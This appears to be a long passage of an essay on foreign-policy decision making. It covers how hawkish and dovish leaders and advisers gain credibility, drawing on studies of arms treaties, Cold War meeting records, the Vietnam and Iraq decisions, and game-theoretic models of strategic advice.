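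Some senators specialise in defence and know as much as the president about the rival. A specialist who endorses a dovish president's treaty can reassure the other senators. But these specialists tend to be hawkish and may want something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

Kreps and colleagues explain why an endorsement can be informative even when the president has bought it. If a specialist would want $10 billion of new weapons to endorse a safe treaty, he would want much more to endorse a dangerous one. His colleagues can see what he received, so they can infer from a low price that the treaty is safe.

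They then compare two pairs of agreements, each pair with one made under a Republican president and one under a Democrat. The first pair came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, and the second limited American and Russian warheads after the Cold War.

| Agreement | President | What he gave for support | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | Trident submarine and B-1 bomber, which he already wanted | 88–2 in favour |
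| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Defence budget growth of about 4%, up from 3% | Carter withdrew it before a vote |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost nothing | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71–26 in favour |

Jimmy Carter had said in his inaugural address that he wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, and he had cancelled the B-1 bomber. To win over doubters of the SALT II arms control treaty, his administration courted Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom others trusted on military matters. Nunn asked for defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter resisted for months before announcing about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he gave up on the treaty. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate, thinks the Senate would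 have ratified it if it had voted in August.

Barack Obama's New START treaty set a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, compared with 1,700 to 2,200 under Bush's treaty. By some counts Bush's cuts were deeper, because New START counted each bomber as a single warhead. Obama spent months seeking the endorsement of Jon Kyl, a Republican who had long opposed arms control treaties. Kyl eventually refused, but the spending promises stayed in place and another Republican, Bob Corker, supported the treaty. Michael McFaul, then on the National Security Council staff, recalled that legislators "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could".

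The pattern fits the argument, but distrust of doves isn't the only possible cause. Obama's treaty contained a new inspection system for senators to question, whereas Bush's relied on one they had already ratified. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, and Republicans had a partisan reason to deny Obama a success. In the model, a senator who wants the president to fail behaves exactly like a more hawkish one, and Kreps and colleagues accept that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

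Nixon's easy success has another explanation. Alexander Haig, then deputy to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, wrote during the 1972 summit that the Republican right would cause difficulties but had "nowhere else to go". A hawk can sometimes make peace because his natural critics have no other leader to support, even if he hasn't convinced them that peace is wise.

Since 1945, Republican presidents have signed more arms treaties with Moscow than Democrats have and won larger majorities for them, but the Senate has not ratified their treaties at a significantly higher rate. Kreps and colleagues conclude that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could also have gone to China, though with more political difficulty.

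This also helps explain how a leader can keep a reputation as a hawk after making peace, or as a dove after buying weapons. The public notices a treaty more than the weapons spending agreed to in return for it. Just before the vote on New START, 83 per cent of Americans told the Pew survey that they had heard little or nothing even about the treaty. A leader can therefore still be seen as a dove while paying for a large programme of new weapons. Anyone who uses a leader's reputation to interpret her next proposal should look at her budgets as well as her treaties.

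### How the rival sees the same gesture

A rapprochement also needs the other side to respond. In the spring of 2021, two survey experiments, with 2,186 and 2,389 respondents, tested how Americans would react to a peace gesture from a foreign hawk or dove. All of them read about a tense rivalry with Russia in the Arctic in 2027. Half read that the Russian president was known for preferring military solutions, and the other half that he was known for preferring diplomacy. In the scenario, he then announced that he was closing some Arctic bases, and respondents said whether the United States should reduce, keep or increase the number of its own.

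In one experiment the United States was locally stronger, with nine bases to Russia's seven, and in the other the numbers were reversed. Some respondents read that Russia was closing one base, and others that it was closing all but two.

| Stronger side in the Arctic | Russian gesture | Support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Closes 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
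| United States | Closes 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | Closes 1 of 9 bases | 18% | Under 3 points |
| Russia | Closes 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one base, about 30 per cent of respondents wanted to reciprocate a hawk's gesture and about 46 per cent a dove's. When Russia was stronger, few wanted to reciprocate, and the difference between hawk and dove was under 3 points and not statistically significant. Yet in both experiments respondents were 31 points more likely to think that a dove sincerely wanted peace than that a hawk did. Even people who believed in a Russian's good intentions didn't want to close bases while their own side was weaker.

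The researchers had expected a larger gesture to reduce the hawk's disadvantage relative to the dove, because a leader planning a trick would hesitate to give away most of his bases. The larger gesture raised support for reciprocating, but it did not significantly narrow the gap between hawk and dove in either experiment. When the United States was stronger, the gap in perceived sincerity was 28 points after the large gesture and 31 after the small one.

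A hawk's reversal can reassure people at home and arouse suspicion abroad. Israelis wanted to know whether leaving Sinai was safe. They could assume that Begin cared about Israel's security, and because he disliked concessions, he was unlikely to propose one without a good reason. This made his proposal stronger evidence that leaving was safe. A foreign public wants to know whether the leader intends to keep the peace, and a hawkish record is evidence that he does not, so that public starts out trusting him less.

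Suppose Americans think a Russian dove is 80 per cent likely to want peace and a Russian hawk 30 per cent likely. Suppose also that either leader would close a base 60 per cent of the time if he wanted peace, and 20 per cent of the time, as a trick, if he didn't. A closure is then three times as likely from a leader who wants peace, so it raises the estimate to 92 per cent for the dove and 56 per cent for the hawk. If a larger gesture were still 60 per cent likely from a leader who wanted peace but only 10 per cent likely as a trick, it would be six times as likely from the leader who wanted peace, and the estimates would rise to 96 and 72 per cent.

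Careful reasoners with these beliefs would narrow the gap from 36 to 24 points when the gesture required a bigger sacrifice. The Americans in the experiments hardly narrowed it. They may have relied on the leader's reputation without thinking much about what he would give up, or they may have thought that even a schemer would close most of the bases.

Governments have more information than survey respondents and may react differently. The results changed little among respondents who resembled political elites in education, income, age, gender and interest in politics, but these respondents also lacked access to intelligence reports. Historical cases are hard to use as evidence too. If doves face more trouble at home, they may make offers only when they expect the rival to welcome them, which would make them look more persuasive abroad than they are.

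### Why a rival might still prefer a hawk

Some leaders have said they would rather deal with a hawk. Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists", since they could do what the left only talked about. According to Kissinger, Sadat thought peace would come from a strong Israeli leader, not an affable one. After Ronald Reagan died, the former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people".

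These leaders wanted a counterpart who could get an agreement accepted at home. An offer is worth little to a rival if the other country's voters or parliament will reject it, so rivals value a hawk's credibility at home even when they doubt his intentions. Goldfien argues that this depends on elections. An elected hawk can win over a public that might reject the same offer from a dove. A dictator has less need to persuade his public, so the rival can choose by sincerity alone and will prefer a dove. The most promising pair, on this view, is an elected hawk and an unelected dove.

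Goldfien tests the idea on Reagan and Gorbachev and on Begin and Sadat. Gorbachev replaced his hawkish foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without worrying about how it would look to the public, whereas elected doves often appoint hawks for political protection. Reagan took the change as a sign that Gorbachev was in charge of foreign policy. Goldfien finds no evidence that Reagan feared Soviet public opinion would block an agreement. In both cases the dove made most of the bold offers, and the hawk persuaded a sceptical electorate to accept the result.

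Some dictators do answer to other people, such as a party leadership or a group of generals. Goldfien argues that a hawk has no special credibility with these people, because they usually know a lot about foreign affairs and the dictator often depends on them for information. Voters can learn something from a hawk's support for peace because he has seen evidence that they haven't, but colleagues who have read the same reports learn much less from it.

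The case studies make this argument plausible but are only a weak test of it. Both pair an elected hawk with an unelected dove and end in peace, so they can't show how often that pairing fails or how often others succeed. Goldfien presents the theory as probabilistic and suggests examining all rivalries. Nixon's trip would be an awkward case in such a study. Mao faced no elections, but he would be hard to call a dove because his army had fought the Americans in Korea.

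## What advisers did in real decisions for war

Inside a government, advice against type can help the president only if the president knows the adviser's leaning and is willing to change course, and if advisers sometimes argue against their leanings. A few selected cases, such as Myers's, can't show how often this happens, but records of American Cold War meetings offer a broader test.

### Hawks usually sound like hawks

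*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) draws on the records of 2,685 meetings in which presidents from Truman to Reagan discussed foreign policy with their advisers. About 29 per cent were formal meetings of the National Security Council and the rest were informal. The records contain 104,504 statements by 1,134 people.

Jost and colleagues estimated each person's leaning from his or her biography. Researchers often call somebody a hawk because of what he recommended, but by that definition nobody could advise against type. The estimates drew on Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite answered 15 questions, such as whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. Jost and colleagues modeled how the answers varied with party, age, gender, education, and military and diplomatic experience, then used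 the model to predict how hawkish each person in the meetings would have been. For senior officials, they also adjusted the estimates for the parties' changing positions, since the Democrats were the more hawkish party in Truman's time.

These estimates are crude because two people with the same background get the same score, even if everyone who worked with them knew that one was far more hawkish. A president would normally know more about an adviser than the model takes into account.

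Advisers' hawkishness scores still predict what they said. In a sample of 425 meetings, coders marked every statement that called for coercion or conflict with an adversary. An adviser at the 80th percentile of hawkishness was 72 per cent more likely to make one than an adviser at the 20th. Hawks also talked more about violence and threats, and doves more about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view. Jost and colleagues note that advisers could gain persuasive power by going against type, but find that on average advisers don't go against type.

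The theory depends on this difference between hawks and doves, because a hawk's call for restraint would surprise nobody if hawks made it as often as doves. But the averages don't show how rarely hawks called for restraint. If the dovish adviser called for force in 10 statements out of 100, the hawk would do so in about 17. The hawk's other 83 statements would include some arguments for restraint and many remarks that had nothing to do with force.

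The meetings seem to have been real discussions. In a smaller sample, about a third of the presidents' statements asked for information or advice, and participants disagreed in 64 per cent of the meetings. Dissent was more common among advisers whose hawkishness differed most from the president's.

### Do the advisers in the room change the decision?

Jost and colleagues also identified 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual (ranging from threats to the use of force) and 248 were cooperative. They averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. The expected number of conflictual decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish mix of advisers as with the most dovish. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, although eight presidents are too few to be sure.

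A president who allowed perfectly for advisers' leanings could show the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that presidents fail to allow for them. Suppose the president in the earlier example initially gives an attack on the valley a 60 per cent chance of success, and a failed war does as much harm as a successful one does good. The president would attack in 81 cases out of 100 after consulting the hawk, 56 after consulting the neutral adviser and 26 after consulting the dove, despite interpreting all three correctly. The hawk recommends attacking on weaker evidence, and the president can't tell from her recommendation alone how weak it is. These figures are invented, so it is a coincidence that they also give a threefold difference.

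Presidents may also invite hawks when they already want to use force. Lyndon Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. Jost and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing meetings within the same administration and accounting for the topics discussed. They also find that advisers' hawkishness varied much more within administrations than between them, so hawkish presidents did not simply hire hawks. Still, statistical controls cannot fully capture a president's reasons for inviting particular advisers.

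The study also relates the mix of advisers to the decision but doesn't trace the effect of each recommendation, so it can't show whether a hawk's argument for restraint influenced presidents more than a dove's. That comparison would be the most direct test of the theory.

### The office is a poor guide to the leaning

Many observers infer an adviser's leaning from the adviser's post, following the saying that "where you stand depends on where you sit". They expect the Department of Defense to favour force and the State Department to favour diplomacy. Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, tested this expectation with 5,404 texts, which are memos to the president and statements made in meetings the president attended. They come from 61 crises in which presidents from Eisenhower to Carter considered using force.

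Schub compared the positions of the civilian leaders of the Defense and State departments in each crisis. Defense was more aggressive in 18 crises and State in 15, and there was no real difference in the other 28. A president who always expected Defense to be more hawkish would have been right in 55 per cent of the 33 crises in which they differed, which is little better than chance.

The same two officials could swap sides from one decision to the next. In 1969 the secretary of state, William Rogers, opposed bombing Cambodia, while the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, approved. In December 1972 Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, was more predictable and never took the most aggressive position in a crisis. But he had a personal reputation as a dove, so his record is weak evidence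 about the effect of the office.

The departments differed much more in what they told the president. State Department officials spoke more about the adversary's politics, such as whether its government was united and how much it would endure, while Defense officials spoke more about forces and weapons. State officials also expressed more uncertainty. Words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable" made up 5.6 per cent of their input, compared with 5.0 per cent for the other agencies. During the Dominican crisis of 1965, Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while a State official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were uncertain.

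Schub attributes such hedging, which a president might take as a sign of dovishness, to the fact that an adversary's politics are harder to observe than its army. He finds more uncertainty in political advice than in military advice even when he compares texts from the same agency. An adviser's post is therefore better evidence of what she knows than of what she wants. The defence minister in the valley example is probably relying on her own department's work if she says that the garrison is too strong to attack. But if she says that the neighbour's government would sooner fall than give up the valley, the president should ask the foreign ministry too.

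Schub's comparison leaves out uniformed officers, whose motives he considers more mixed. It also covers only crises, and he thinks departments may follow their own interests more closely when the president is paying less attention.

The American intervention in Lebanon from 1982 to 1984 also reversed the expected roles. *Elizabeth Saunders' "The Insiders' Game"*, a pair of reviews by Karlin and Burrows of a 2024 book on how elites shape American wars, describes State Department and White House officials who wanted deeper involvement and a Department of Defense that resisted it. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was a hawk, so his caution went against his known leaning. His advice helped limit what the marines did, but President Reagan kept them there until early 1984, after a bombing had killed 241 American servicemen. Saunders attributes the withdrawal partly to aides who convinced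 Reagan that the mission was becoming a political liability. A hawk's warning can therefore fail to persuade a president for many months, even when it is right and comes from the department that has to do the fighting.

### What the public gets to hear

Advisers can also influence voters. In a survey of 5,500 American adults published by the think tank CNAS (2013), Golby, Dropp and Feaver told some respondents what military leaders thought of using force abroad. Hearing that military leaders opposed it reduced support by 7 percentage points, while hearing that they endorsed it raised support by only 3. A later article, *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, also finds, from nearly 12,000 interviews, that opposition has the larger effect.

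The theory predicts this result if the public assumes that generals lean towards force. But people may pay more attention to warnings than to reassurance, whoever gives them. The cues also influenced Republicans most, which could reflect trust in the armed forces more than reasoning about the generals' leaning.

Presidents try to control which of their advisers' views voters hear. Saunders illustrates this with a survey experiment and a study of the 2009 decision to send more troops to Afghanistan, in which the president bargained with the advisers who could most affect public opinion. An experimenter can tell respondents that a senior adviser opposes a war, but a president will work hard to keep that adviser from saying so publicly. Damaging statements may therefore reach the public weakened or not at all, while helpful ones get extra publicity. As a result, the effects measured in experiments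 may seldom appear in practice.

In 2009 the military wanted a large counterinsurgency campaign in Afghanistan, and Vice President Joe Biden wanted a narrower effort against terrorists. President Barack Obama was closer to Biden's view but feared opposition from the military. He decided to send 30,000 more troops and announce when they would start to leave. In the final meetings he told his advisers to voice any disagreement then, because he would expect their "wholehearted support" afterwards. When he announced the decision at the West Point military academy, his whole national security team sat in the front row.

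Television viewers saw agreement among people who had disagreed widely. Burrows doubts that Obama needed to compromise, since his party briefly held 60 Senate seats and passed his healthcare law without a Republican vote. Saunders thinks Obama was more concerned with keeping his team together, especially Robert Gates, the defence secretary he had kept on from the Bush administration.

### What a bought endorsement tells voters

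Saunders argues in *War and the Inner Circle* (2015) that presidents bargain with elites because elites are few, well informed and able to block what the president wants. A president can offer a senator or a general something specific, which is impossible with millions of voters. In a 2024 Brookings discussion of her book *The Insiders' Game*, Saunders argues that this bargaining makes war more likely even if most elites are not warmongers.

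Saunders gives the example of a Democratic president who wants to stay out of a conflict but fears looking weak. The most useful ally would be a famous hawk such as John Bolton, who served as Donald Trump's national security adviser, but the president would have to concede a lot to win Bolton's support for restraint. A Republican president who wants to fight can win over doves with smaller concessions, such as seeking authorisation from Congress or the United Nations. Saunders concludes that Democratic presidents sometimes find it easier to fight what they hope will be a small war than to stay out. Kori Schake, a defence scholar on the panel, objected that the public is often hawkish and that force may sometimes be the best available option.

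If a hawk endorses restraint in exchange for something, voters can easily read too much into it. In the earlier example, the hawk's honest advice against attacking lowered the estimated chance of success from 60 to 16 per cent. Voters who began at 60 per cent and mistook the traded endorsement for honest advice would lower their estimate just as far.

Suppose the president wants to avoid war and can secretly win the adviser over in half of the cases in which she would have recommended attacking. She then endorses restraint 70 per cent of the time when an attack would fail, up from 40, and 52.5 per cent of the time when it would succeed, up from 5. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.3, so her endorsement should lower voters' estimate of the chance of success only to 53 per cent, but voters who don't know about the deal will still lower it to 16 per cent.

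In the arms treaty debates discussed by Kreps and colleagues, other senators could see what a senator got for supporting a treaty and judge the treaty by it. Bargains inside an administration are usually harder to see. In return for support, an adviser might get a promotion, more troops for the mission or a promise about the next decision.

Some advisers endorse a war without being offered anything in return. Payne (2023) quotes Admiral Michael Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the usual practice: "you have the debate, the president makes the decision, and we march on". An officer who follows this practice will publicly support a war he argued against in private. His support shows that he accepts civilian control, but voters can't infer from it that he thinks the war is wise.

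The president is better informed, having heard the argument before the bargain. Obama knew which members of the front row had disagreed with him.

### Vietnam, March 1968

Clark Clifford, a lawyer who had advised Democratic presidents since Truman, became defence secretary on 1 March 1968. Johnson chose him to replace Robert McNamara, who had lost faith in the Vietnam War. Clifford was known as a hawk, partly because he had argued against pausing the bombing of North Vietnam. But in 1965 he had privately warned Johnson against a large ground war, and he supported the war only after Johnson had committed the troops.

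At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. American commanders then asked for about 206,000 more troops, and Johnson put Clifford in charge of reviewing the request. Clifford later recalled asking the Joint Chiefs whether that number would be enough, how long the war would last and what the plan for victory was. Their answers did not satisfy him. His first report recommended sending about 22,000 troops and studying the rest of the request, but during March he argued more and more firmly for winding down the war.

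On 26 March Johnson met the Wise Men, a group of senior outside advisers. One of them, Dean Acheson, had been Truman's secretary of state and had helped design the policy of containing communism. In November 1967 almost all of the group had told Johnson to persevere, but now most of them, including Acheson, advised him to start disengaging. A few, such as General Maxwell Taylor, disagreed. On 31 March Johnson announced that he was stopping the bombing of most of North Vietnam and would not run for re-election. He sent only a small fraction of the troops his commanders had requested.

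This is probably as close as a real case comes to the theory. People with hawkish records had changed their advice within five months, and Clifford could explain what had changed his mind. But the Wise Men's agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because they had heard the same official briefings the evening before. If those briefings were too gloomy, most of the group could have made the same mistake. Johnson suspected as much and asked to hear what the briefers had told them.

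Johnson had other reasons to change course. Senator Eugene McCarthy, running against the war, had done unexpectedly well against him in the New Hampshire primary on 12 March, and Robert Kennedy had entered the race four days later. A run on gold was threatening the dollar. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had already suggested a partial bombing halt, and Johnson had not approved the large troop request. The advice seems to have pushed him further in the direction he was already moving.

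The Wise Men may also have influenced Johnson without teaching him anything about Vietnam. Saunders argues that his main political task at home was to manage elites, and she calls him the "Olympic champion" of building a consensus for war. Once Acheson and the others turned against escalation, he could no longer count on that consensus, so he might have made the same speech even if he still thought the war was winnable.

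### Iraq, 2003

Colin Powell, George W. Bush's secretary of state, was a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He was widely regarded as the member of Bush's inner circle most reluctant to use force. In the summer of 2002 he warned Bush about the consequences of invading Iraq, including the burden of governing it afterwards, but his warning had little effect. In January 2003 Bush asked him to endorse an invasion, and he agreed. On 5 February Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. The invasion began in March, and investigators later found no stockpiles.

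Vice President Dick Cheney and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, were already enthusiastic, so their support for the war was no surprise. Powell's support was more striking, and Karlin notes that his public standing made it especially valuable to Bush. It probably did little to change Bush's mind, since he was already close to a decision when he asked for it. Powell, a former soldier, may have thought it his duty to agree. If so, his endorsement was an example of Mullen's rule and gave the public less information than it seemed to.

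Powell appears to have believed what he said about the weapons. He spent several days at the CIA going through the evidence and removed claims he thought were weak. His case shows that an honest adviser who overcomes his reluctance can still be wrong, because his advice depends on the evidence he has seen.

Suppose intelligence agencies report banned weapons in 90 per cent of the countries that have them and in 30 per cent of those that don't. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it would raise the probability of weapons from 50 to 75 per cent. If a dove knows nothing else about the weapons, his endorsement of war can't be stronger evidence of them than the report, however much he dislikes war. If a hawk endorses the war after reading the same report, the president learns nothing more about the weapons.

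The evidence may also have reflected other people's leanings. Jost and colleagues describe advisers in the Bush administration who were convinced that Iraq had such weapons and told intelligence officers to look for signs of them. If their account is right, the hawks influenced the search that produced the evidence Powell relied on.

Powell's endorsement also rested on intelligence from outside his own department. Schub points out that the worst American misjudgements about postwar Iraq concerned its politics, including its sectarian divisions and capacity to govern itself. These were the State Department's speciality, but Bush gave it little say before the war. Powell's warning about governing Iraq was easy to dismiss because people expected him to be cautious, yet it proved much more accurate than his case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

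## When the leaning is uncertain or the reversal is staged

Powell's endorsement of the Iraq war impressed people because they expected caution from him, and advisers can notice this as well as voters. A hawk who knows that the president gives extra weight to advice against type has a reason to argue for restraint now and then, regardless of the evidence. A real president also has to estimate each adviser's leaning, which the president in the earlier examples usually knew. Each recommendation changes that estimate, so an honest adviser has a reason to avoid sounding like a hawk.

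### An enemy who tells the truth

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a decision maker who relies on an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the decision maker wants and tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They face a series of decisions, and after each one the decision maker finds out whether the advice was true. An enemy who lies at the first opportunity loses his influence, so he may do better to give good advice for a while and save the lie for an important decision.

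Suppose the president faces a border raid this year and a war over the valley next year. Following true advice gains the president 1 on the raid or 5 on the war, following false advice loses the same amount, and ignoring the adviser gains nothing. An enemy adviser's payoffs are the reverse of the president's. The president thinks the adviser is 60 per cent likely to be a friend.

An enemy adviser who lies about the raid gains 1, but the president then ignores him about the war. If he tells the truth about the raid, he loses 1 but can then lie about the war and gain 5, for a total of 4, so he tells the truth first. The president knows this and still does best to follow the advice both times, because the adviser is more likely to be a friend than an enemy. If the war mattered less than twice as much as the raid, the enemy would lie about the raid.

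The president learns nothing about the adviser from the good advice about the raid, since a friend and an enemy would both have given it. The chance that the adviser is a friend is still 60 per cent.

A more suspicious president learns more. Suppose the chance that the adviser is a friend is only 40 per cent. If every enemy told the truth about the raid, the president would ignore the adviser about the war, and an enemy would gain nothing from having given good advice. In equilibrium, a third of enemies therefore lie about the raid. True advice about the raid then raises the chance that the adviser is a friend from 40 to 50 per cent, and the president follows that adviser about the war four times in ten, which makes an enemy indifferent between lying about the raid and waiting to lie about the war.

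Lies are harder to detect when honest advisers also make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information and found that a dishonest adviser can deceive people repeatedly without their ever being sure that he is lying. Suppose an honest adviser is wrong a quarter of the time, and a dishonest one, who lies in half of all cases, is wrong half the time. One wrong forecast then lowers the chance that the adviser is honest from 60 to 43 per cent, whereas in Sobel's model it would have proved him dishonest.

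*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) gives a wartime example. German intelligence gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used it to send Moscow reports, some of them accurate and important. The Germans presumably wanted Moscow to trust the network when a decisive moment came.

One experiment paired advisers with decision makers for twenty rounds. Some advisers were computer programs that always told the truth, and the others were people who earned more the further the decision maker's choice was from the truth. The fifth round counted five or ten times as much as the others. About a quarter of the human advisers told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth, compared with the 8 to 18 per cent that would be expected in equilibrium. This tactic earned more than any other that participants used, because most decision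 makers who had not yet heard a lie did not become more cautious in the fifth round. A president could easily make the same mistake, since the most trusted adviser before a war will be the one who has been right about smaller things.

### A hawk who opposes the small war

A hawkish minister agrees with the president whenever an attack would clearly succeed, so she is not an enemy in Sobel's sense. But she too can build her reputation, for example by opposing a minor operation she would normally support in the hope of seeming balanced when the valley comes up.

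The earlier hawk said "don't attack" in 5 per cent of cases in which an attack would succeed and 40 per cent of those in which it would fail. For the neutral adviser, the figures were 20 per cent and 80 per cent. Suppose a minor operation has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the president thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the minister is that hawk and a 20 per cent chance that she is neutral. Suppose also that a hawk sometimes stages dissent, saying "don't attack" when she would otherwise have said "attack".

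| Share of a hawk's "attack" cases in which she stages dissent | Likelihood ratio of "don't attack" | Chance of success after "don't attack" | Chance that she is a hawk after "don't attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 20% | 63% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 31% | 71% |
| 25% | 2.2 | 40% | 78% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 49% | 84% |
| All | 1.1 | 57% | 90% |

In 1,000 decisions like those in the third row, the president would hear "don't attack" 402 times. The attack would have succeeded in 162 of those cases, and the hawk would have staged 114 of those 162 mistaken warnings.

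Even occasional staging greatly weakens the credibility of a hawk's warnings, because sincere ones are rare and false ones soon outnumber them. If the president would attack whenever the chance of success is above one in three, a hawkish minister's warnings, including the honest ones, stop affecting the decision once she stages dissent in more than about 13 per cent of these cases.

The last column shows a limit on staging. A neutral adviser says "don't attack" in 44 per cent of cases. If a hawk staged dissent in more than about 31 per cent of her "attack" cases, she would say "don't attack" more often than a neutral adviser does, and her dissent would make her look more hawkish. A hawk who only wants to seem moderate therefore has no reason to stage dissent more often than that.

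One staged warning also adds little to her credibility. If hawks stage dissent 10 per cent of the time, and the president also starts by giving the valley attack a 60 per cent chance of success, her later call for that attack raises the estimate to 74 per cent, compared with 72 per cent if she had supported the minor operation. To change the decision, she would need several such occasions or a president who was already close to attacking.

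### An honest adviser who is afraid of looking biased

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that even an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants may lie. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

Suppose the president suspects that the foreign minister is a dove who wants as small an attack as possible whatever the evidence. There is an even chance that this suspicion is correct. If it isn't, the minister is honest and shares the president's aims. The minister's file is right three times in four about whether an attack would succeed. The president initially puts the chance of success at 50 per cent, and makes the attack larger the likelier it is to succeed. The two will face a similar decision later, after everyone has learned whether this attack was a good idea.

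On the later decision, the minister no longer has a reputation to protect. If he is honest, he will report what the file shows, and if he is a dove, he will say "hold back". His "hold back" will carry more weight the more the president trusts him by then, so an honest minister wants to earn that trust beforehand. If a dove always says "hold back", the minister's advice on the present decision can raise or lower that trust.

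| What the minister says now | What turns out to be right | Chance that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | Either | 100% |
| "Hold back" | Holding back | 43% |
| "Hold back" | Attacking | 20% |

Even a correct warning lowers the president's trust in the adviser from 50 to 43 per cent, because a dove would have given the same warning and would have been right more often in such cases.

Now suppose the honest minister reads a discouraging file, meaning the true chance of success is 25 per cent. If he says "hold back", the president's estimate falls to 42 per cent. If he says "attack", it rises to 75 per cent and the president makes a much larger attack than the evidence justifies, but will trust him completely next time. In Morris's model the harm grows with the square of the error, and with these figures the minister will tell the truth unless the later decision matters about 12 times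 as much as this one. The later decision stands for all the advice he hopes to give in the rest of his career, so a single air strike could easily matter less than a twelfth as much.

If the future matters enough, the advice carries no information. As honest ministers endorse more strikes they don't believe in, "hold back" becomes a surer sign of a dove, and the president pays less attention to it. A dove then gains less by saying it, so he starts endorsing strikes too. Eventually both kinds of minister talk alike, which is the babbling described earlier.

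Honest advisers do not face this problem in Sobel's model, because the enemy there wants the wrong decision, whether that is to attack or to hold back. Neither recommendation is suspicious in itself, so an honest adviser can give either without looking like an enemy. Morris's result depends on everyone knowing the direction of the possible bias. A leader needs the same knowledge to find advice against an adviser's leaning especially credible, so honest advisers are most tempted to fake such advice when leaders are most inclined to believe it.

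*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri 2024) found something similar among college students, who stated different views on sensitive political questions in public than in private. The public statements were 30 to 50 per cent less informative, according to Orlando's summary of the research, *Political Opinions Under Pressure*. The students were giving opinions to their peers, though, while the minister is reporting on a file to his employer. Speaking in private would help him less than it helped them, because he cares about the president's opinion of him. Humphrey's exclusion from the Vietnam discussions suggests that such a minister may have good reason to worry about that opinion.

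### Leaders who act against their own information

Pandering means choosing a policy for how it makes one look, even though one's own information favors a different policy. In the supplemental appendix to *Foreign Policy Appointments*, Malis describes how pandering could lead a dove to fight a war she thinks is a mistake, or a hawk to concede when he thinks his country should fight.

Suppose voters think a dovish president is equally likely to be a moderate, who fights when the evidence favours war, or an extreme dove, who never fights. War is worthwhile in half of all crises. The president is in fact a moderate whose information is right four times in five, and this time it points against war. If she fights, voters will be certain that she is a moderate. If she stays out, their estimate will fall to one in three, because an extreme dove always stays out and a moderate does so only half the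 time. In Malis's model her chance of re-election equals that estimate, so fighting raises it by 67 percentage points. If a right decision is worth 1 more than a wrong one, fighting against her information lowers the expected value of her decision by 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2). She will therefore pander to voters by fighting if holding office is worth more than 0.9 to her.

An independent adviser can sometimes remove a president's temptation to fight in order to prove herself. If voters know that the defence secretary would protest against a bad decision, they can treat his silence when she stays out of a war as evidence that staying out was right.

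Malis considers three cases in which an American president may have pandered. In 1976, with an election coming, President Gerald Ford chose diplomacy over military support for pro-American groups in Rhodesia. Because the policy was unpopular, earlier researchers concluded that Ford was not pandering, but Malis suggests that he may have been trying to show that he was a moderate hawk. In 1980, President Carter sent a failed military mission to rescue the hostages in Tehran. He probably believed in the mission, since records show that almost all of his advisers favoured it, although a dove who uses force before an election looks like a clear case of pandering. President Clinton's decision to expand NATO quickly is a better example of pandering, because most experts opposed it and Clinton was under pressure not to appear weak.

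Without the records of his meetings, a historian could easily have classed Carter with Clinton. Voters judging such a decision at the time don't have those records.

Malis also mentions that an adviser might recommend war to a dovish president, even when her own information weighs against it, to find out whether the president is ever willing to fight. This motive has nothing to do with the adviser's reputation. Malis rules it out by assumption in the main model, but a leader who has just appointed a new team might keep it in mind.

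### What reputation does for the leader

Concern for her reputation can also restrain a biased adviser, who may report some unwelcome evidence instead of making the same recommendation every time. Morris calls this the discipline effect. The decision maker can also learn from her early advice whether to trust her later. In Morris's model, these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm done when honest advisers lie.

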